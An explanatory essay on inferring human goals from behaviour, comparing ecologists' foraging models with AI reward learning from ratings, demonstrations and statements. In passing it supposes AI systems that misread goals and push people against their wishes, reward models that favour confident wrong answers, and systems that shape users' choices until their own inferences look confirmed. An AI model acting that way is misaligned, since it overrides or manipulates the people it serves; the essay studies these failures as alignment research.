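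Foraging researchers add another step by using the rate of energy intake as a substitute for fitness. Illius writes in *Evolution of the control of food intake* that this has notably advanced understanding of which foods and patches animals choose. The substitution assumes that other things are equal, and few researchers have asked when an animal should stop feeding. The bird's goal could then be leaving descendants, gaining energy quickly or eating red things. An evolutionary argument links these goals in the environment where the preference evolved, but does not guarantee that they will stay linked elsewhere. Orzack and Sober similarly note that a trait may have become optimal in a different environment or in an ancestral species.

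Selection favoured sexual desire in people because it led to children, but couples who use contraception want sex without wanting a child. An observer who assumed their goal was reproduction would have to treat their use of contraception as a mistake.

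## What does this record imply for AI systems that infer human goals?

Developers infer people's goals so that AI systems can act on them, which means a wrong inference can directly cause harm. A biologist who wrongly treated contraception as a mistake would publish a wrong paper, but an AI system that made the same error might try to get a couple to stop using it.

Chatbot developers learn what people want mostly from comparisons and ratings. People, or AI models standing in for them, read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developers fit a reward function to these choices, then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly on it. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an early version in which people compared short segments of a program's behaviour. The program trained on the reward function fitted to their choices while they made further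 comparisons.

Picking an answer is also behaviour, and inferring a reward from it requires a model of how people pick. A common model gives the probability of choosing answer A over answer B as

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers.

Suppose that raters value a correct answer 2 units more than a wrong one but notice the mistake only half the time. They pick the correct answer 88 per cent of the time when they notice the mistake and guess when they don't, so they pick it 69 per cent of the time overall. The developers infer from this that correctness is worth only 0.8 units, because they treat missed mistakes as evidence that raters care less about accuracy. Suppose the same raters pick a confident answer over an equally accurate hesitant one 73 per cent of the time, which makes confidence worth 1 unit. The fitted reward is then higher for a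 confident wrong answer than for a hesitant correct one, although raters who noticed the mistake would usually prefer the correct answer.

Other systems learn from actions, as Google Maps does from recorded trips. Films and books record far more of human life but are hard to use, as Steinhardt and Evans explain in a 2017 essay on inverse reinforcement learning with a wrong model. If a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, a system needs a theory of how minds work to decide whether the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values. Click logs are easier to interpret but have systematic gaps. They may show a student reading course notes every day but omit the exam she was studying for.

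### A planner and a reward

Every method of this kind assumes something about how well people pursue their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever turns a reward into behaviour, including every bias and weakness. If π is the person's behaviour in every possible situation, then

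p(R) = π.

The observer sees a person's behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner that turns it into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function.

Suppose a woman sets her alarm for six so that she can run before work, and most mornings she switches it off and goes back to sleep. At least four pairs fit:

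- She wants to run, but her planner gives too much weight to the next ten minutes.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, including setting alarms and switching them off, and she plans perfectly.
- She wants nothing, and her planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward.
- She wants to avoid running, and her planner is the reverse of the one in the first explanation.

The last pair, odd as it sounds, follows from a simple definition. Let −p be the planner that responds to any reward R as p would respond to −R. Then −p(−R) = p(R), so reversing both the planner and the goal leaves the behaviour unchanged. A system that accepted the first explanation might put her alarm on the far side of the room, while one that accepted the last might hide her shoes.

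Changing the surroundings helped to identify a rational agent's rewards, but it does not help here because the reversed pair predicts the same behaviour as the original in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem on corrupted rewards to show that, whatever a system does, some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half the greatest loss possible under any reward function.

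### Would the simplest explanation be right?

Scientists face the same difficulty whenever many theories fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by their Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that describes both.

Suppose a sensible account of the runner's planner and reward takes 10 million bits. Applying the planner to the reward produces her behaviour, so a program for her behaviour alone needs hardly any more bits. Another short instruction turns that program into the absurd account, in which she wants exactly what she does. If these steps add 20 bits, the absurd account takes at most 10,000,020. The reversed account adds only two minus signs to the sensible one, and a program that searches for the lowest number in a list is about as short as one that searches for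 the highest.

This shows that the absurd accounts are nearly as simple as the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that they are simpler, because a sensible account has to specify information that the behaviour does not contain, including how biased the person is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures and individuals, and some people change theirs after hearing an argument, so a sensible account contains some of the views of whoever wrote it.

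One reply is that 20 bits can matter a great deal. A common way to favour simplicity halves a theory's probability for each extra bit, so a theory 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less probable. If a planner and a reward produce the woman's behaviour, the shortest description of it may well include both, and the account in which she wants whatever she does would then be longer. This is a good argument against that account, but not against the reversed one, which may be no longer than the original.

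The reply also assumes that people have something like a planner and a reward inside them. De Rugy's experiments on wrist muscles suggest that some behaviour is just habit, and the shortest description of a habit might contain no goal.

Another reply is that the same argument would count against physics, which succeeds even though a physicist could divide the history of the universe between laws and starting conditions in absurd ways. But two divisions that predict the same events are equally useful to a physicist, whereas an AI system meant to help has to act on the reward it infers. It therefore has to distinguish the goal behind the behaviour from the mistakes in it.

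Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. A developer could build a few of them into a system, such as the assumption that people seldom do the exact opposite of what they want, and have the system learn the rest from data.

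### Wrong beliefs and long plans

The practical danger is that the assumptions built into real systems are wrong. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A system that assumes she knew the opening hours will infer that she wanted a walk. Similarly, a system that assumes people remember their passwords may infer that someone who keeps forgetting them enjoys resetting them.

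Their most detailed example is a simulation of Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last day. The work costs her 1 unit, and the system has to infer how much she values finishing. A rational agent in this setting would do the work on the first day or never. After she has waited six days, a system that assumes she is rational apart from random errors infers with very high confidence that finishing is worth less to her than the work costs. When she finishes on the ninth day, it attributes the whole sequence to random error and returns roughly to its original estimate.

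A second system allows that Alice may be a hyperbolic discounter. To such a person, tedium tomorrow always feels much lighter than tedium today, so she puts off the tedious work until waiting any longer would mean missing the deadline. This system never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring.

Long plans can also make predictive accuracy a poor test of whether a system has inferred the right goal. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A system that infers he enjoys boring work predicts his actions correctly 99 per cent of the time. A system that infers the real plan but makes two small mistakes about the details would score 98 per cent and look worse. Similarly, in Berniker's cliff experiment, the predicted paths correlated highly with people's real ones, although the fitted cost function failed most of the detailed tests.

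A system may also be wrong about what a person could have done, like the observer who could not see the fence across the lawn. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies such errors, which can be catastrophic.

An AI system's mistakes about people's goals may come less from their biases than from the system's wrong assumptions about those biases. In simulations in *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), treating a biased person as rational apart from random errors harmed inference far more than the biases themselves did. In one maze, a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because she can't see the better one farther away. A system that assumes she can see both infers that the near one must be almost as good.

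### How much damage does a small error do?

Nobody will ever have a perfect model of human behaviour, so it matters whether a nearly correct model is enough to infer a nearly correct reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one.

Hong and colleagues also have a discouraging result for actions that vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of recorded actions, they can construct a person who differs from the system's model by as little as they like, but whose reward the system gets badly wrong. They give this person a peculiar fondness for exactly the recorded actions, and make that fondness depend on her reward. The system then wrongly treats the quirk as evidence about what she wants. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because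 a real person's quirks would not line up with whatever actions someone happened to record.

The encouraging result requires that people's choices respond to their rewards in a regular way, which mathematicians call strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the value of chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla popular again. Then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D,

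where D measures how badly the model predicts the person's actions and c how sharply those actions depend on the reward. Improving the model therefore lowers the limit on the error.

This guarantee can be very weak. Hong and colleagues also give a limit on D for a system that misjudges how patient someone is. If there are five possible actions, no reward exceeds 1, and the system assumes a discount factor of 0.90 when the person's is 0.89, the limit is about 9. A system within that limit could assign a 1 in 9,000 chance to an action the person always takes.

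The experiments are more reassuring than the formula. In simulated mazes, people overestimated their control or were short-sighted, and small errors in the model of their behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing a game in which they landed a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the system's model from near-perfect play towards this human pattern, its estimate of the pad's position steadily improved. But the reward was a single number, and the researchers improved the model by mixing in more and more of the correct one. Developers who don't know the correct model may improve theirs in one respect and leave it wrong in another.

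In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate prove that a system that assumes people are perfectly rational is guaranteed to identify the best behaviour only if that assumption is exactly right. A system that expects random errors can be wrong about how often people make each mistake and still identify the best behaviour, provided that they choose the best action more often than any other. This result does not cover Alice, who chose the worse action eight days out of nine.

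The tolerance also disappears if the system is wrong about how patient people are or how their surroundings work. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the resulting error on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all behaviour in the same order, to 1, for rewards that rank it in reverse. The error can reach 0.5 however small the mistake about patience or surroundings.

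An observer who gets an animal's discount factor slightly wrong can infer a reward that would produce different behaviour. Suppose a bee's discount factor is 0.90 and nectar is worth 1 unit to her, but an observer assumes a discount factor of 0.91. The observer can add 910 units for flying to the flowers and subtract 1,000 for flying home on the next step. At 0.91 the two cancel, since 0.91 × 1,000 = 910, so the altered reward fits her behaviour as well as the original. At 0.90 they leave a gain of 10 units, ten times the value of the nectar, so a bee with this reward and her real discount factor would fly back and forth even if the flowers were empty.

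The damage depends on allowing such enormous terms. If the observer may add only 9.1 and subtract 10, the leftover is 0.1, and nectar still matters most. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward remains among those allowed. Hong and colleagues restricted them to one unknown number in each experiment and assumed that perfect knowledge of the person's behaviour would identify it. These choices explain much of the difference between the two sets of results. Developers can make inference stable by considering only a few possible goals, but they then rely on having listed the right ones, as Berret and colleagues relied on their eight candidate costs for reaching.

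Skalse and Abate also object to the way Hong and colleagues measure error. A small numerical error does not guarantee that a system will act well. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for visiting a place are very close, but the first makes an agent seek the place and the second makes it stay away. Rewards of 1 and 100 are far apart but can lead to the same behaviour.

### Learning people's biases from data

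A developer might let the system learn a person's biases instead of assuming them in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator, some short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation. Each moved around a grid where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. A neural network learned to imitate the demonstrator's planner, and the researchers then worked backwards through the network to infer the rewards.

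Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means that this cannot work without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way on similar grids. They either gave the system the true rewards for 7,000 grids or started the network as a nearly optimal planner and let it adjust. They scored each method by how much true reward an agent would collect by pursuing the inferred reward. They also tested how well each method predicted the demonstrator's moves after the walls had changed. The table gives the results for an optimal demonstrator.

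| How the system modelled the planner | True reward collected (% of maximum) | Moves predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 87.3 | 61.3 |
| Network trained to be optimal with random errors | 73.9 | 59.8 |
| Network learned from grids with known rewards | 86.9 | 62.0 |
| Network learned, starting near optimal | 88.5 | 63.6 |
| Network learned, with no such start | 2.6 | 72.4 |
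| Exact calculation of optimal planning | 98.1 | 25.7 |

A developer who judged these methods only by how well they predicted moves would have picked one that found an almost worthless reward. The method that predicted moves worst found the best reward. Even a correct reward may not show which move a demonstrator will choose, because several moves are often equally good.

Averaged over all 12 demonstrators, the two successful ways of learning the planner collected 89.5 and 86.4 per cent of the maximum. Assuming random errors gave 79.7 per cent, and assuming perfect rationality gave 67.0. Shah and colleagues nevertheless call their findings mixed, because the network was a much less accurate planner than an exact calculation, and they think this loss of accuracy outweighs the gain from learning biases. That verdict is somewhat harsh, because the exact calculation averaged only 71.9 per cent,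 having fallen below 10 for some demonstrators who chose partly at random. But all the demonstrators were simulated, and people may have different biases in different tasks.

A system can also infer beliefs and costs together. Straub and colleagues simulated 100 sets of behaviour in which people fell short of a target because of their expectations, their dislike of overshooting, or both. Their method estimated each cause more accurately when the other was already known.

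Varying how clearly people see the target helps to separate the two, and an AI system could do something similar by comparing what people do when they are well informed with what they do when they are badly informed. If the woman who walked to the closed café stops going at that hour once her phone shows the opening times, she wanted coffee, but if she still goes, she may like the walk. Shah's and Straub's methods both need something besides the behaviour itself, whether a known reward, an assumption of near-rationality or control over what people can see.

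### Systems that ask

A system that is unsure of a person's goal can use its uncertainty to decide whether to act or ask. Suppose a household robot thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its owner wants coffee and a 30 per cent chance that she wants tea. The right drink is worth 10 units to her and the wrong one −10, so making coffee is worth 4 on average. If the robot asks, it can make the right drink, but the interruption reduces that value by 1, so asking is worth 9. With these values, the robot should ask unless it is more than 95 per cent sure which drink she wants.

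Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave this kind of reasoning a general form in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They describe a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. They prove that acting as she would alone is not, in general, the person's best strategy. A cook who likes soup best and salad nearly as much would always make soup for herself, and a robot watching her would learn nothing about salad. She would do better to make a salad once as a demonstration, but the robot would have to recognise it as one rather than conclude that she no longer liked soup.

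Early methods for solving the game could handle only very small examples. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a much faster calculation that no longer requires the person to be rational. In the paper's larger examples, the simulated person taught the robot, and the robot earned her more reward by interpreting her actions as teaching. The robot still needs a model of how she behaves.

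Uncertainty protects people only if the system is unsure when it should be. In Steinhardt and Evans's simulation, the system that assumed the person was rational was very confident, and wrong, after six days. A robot that reasoned this way would have no reason to ask Alice whether she wanted help with her paper. The system that allowed for procrastination stayed unsure because its developers had thought to include that possibility. No developer can list every way people fall short of their goals, so a sensible robot would ask somewhat more often than it calculates it needs to.

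What people say can also settle questions that their behaviour leaves open. If the woman with the alarm says she wishes she ran more, that favours the explanation that her planner is at fault. Suppose her behaviour in the mornings is four times as likely if she prefers sleep, and her statement is nine times as likely if she prefers running. Multiplying the two gives odds of 9 to 4 in favour of running. But if she was talking to her doctor, she may have wanted to make a good impression, and the nine should be much lower. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) addresses sources that conflict because the model behind at least one of them may be wrong. It proposes that the system then consider a wider range of possible rewards instead of just multiplying the evidence.

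Statements depend on circumstances too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. Statements are still valuable because they are likely to mislead for different reasons than actions do. If weakness of will keeps the woman in bed, she can still say that she would rather be running.

### Are preferences the right thing to infer?

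All these remedies aim to estimate people's preferences better. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that this is the wrong target. In their view, people form preferences from their values and reasons, and a ranking of outcomes leaves out much of both. People may also hold values that they cannot measure on a common scale. Someone choosing between caring for a parent and taking a job abroad may have no relative weights for the two, so any weights in a reward function would be made up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their role, such as assistant, and that the people affected should agree on those standards.

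Human professions already work partly this way. A doctor knows that she must explain the risks of an operation and obtain consent, even without knowing the patient's complete reward function. Such a rule also limits the damage if she guesses wrong about what the patient wants.

Standards don't remove the need for inference, though. An assistant that books a journey still has to infer whether its user would rather save money or time. Groups affected by a system may also disagree about what its standards should be. The proposal is most persuasive for high-stakes decisions with conflicting values, where a small error in an inferred reward could do the most harm. For a low-stakes choice, such as coffee or tea, an estimate of the person's preference is probably good enough.

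### Where the comparison with animals breaks down

Ecologists can use fitness as an outside standard to rule out most possible goals, such as a bee preferring empty flowers, before they watch a single animal. Developers of AI systems have no such standard for people. Some researchers hope to recover people's goals by explaining human biases as shortcuts that made sense in our ancestors' environments. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false.

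Even for animals, fitness doesn't rule out the reversed pair, because selection acts on what animals do. A starling that wanted to starve but always did the opposite of what it wanted would feed and reproduce as well as any other. Ecologists can ignore this possibility because they define an animal's currency as whatever its behaviour promotes. A developer who applied that definition to people would have to conclude that the woman with the alarm wants to sleep in.

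Ecologists can also put a bird in a new habitat, move its feeder or raise another group as a control. Companies run experiments on their users, but they cannot ethically vary people's wealth, health or upbringing to see what they value. They also tend to have short records of many people instead of long records of a few. As Steinhardt and Evans point out, if support for a politician rises by 2 per cent in polls of different people, 2 per cent of people may have switched to her, or 6 per cent may have switched to her while 4 per cent switched away. Records of different users on different days may likewise not show whether each person's goals are stable.

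People can explain some of their goals, whereas a bee cannot say whether she left the flowers to save energy or to get information from other bees. But a cyclist may be able to say why she is riding to work and still not know what her muscles minimise on the way. An AI system can therefore learn more by asking people about their plans and reasons than by asking about the small, practised actions that make up most recorded behaviour.

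Ecologists and AI systems also use the inferred goal differently. An ecologist uses a fitted currency to predict what an animal will do, and most animals stay within a familiar range of behaviour. A powerful AI system may search for whatever scores highest on the inferred reward, including options that no person has ever had. The cliff experiment showed the risk on a small scale, since the errors in predicted height grew once people had to push hard.

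People's goals also depend partly on what they have already chosen. Someone who tries the piano because an app suggested a lesson may come to love it, and her later choices will then seem to confirm that the app had inferred her goals correctly. Starlings likewise preferred a food source because of how hungry they had been when they learned about it. An experimenter could train other starlings without that history, but no one can observe what the pianist would have chosen without the suggestion. A system that influences the choices it learns from can therefore make its own inferences come true, and more data on her choices will not show whether she already had the goal or acquired it by following the suggestion.
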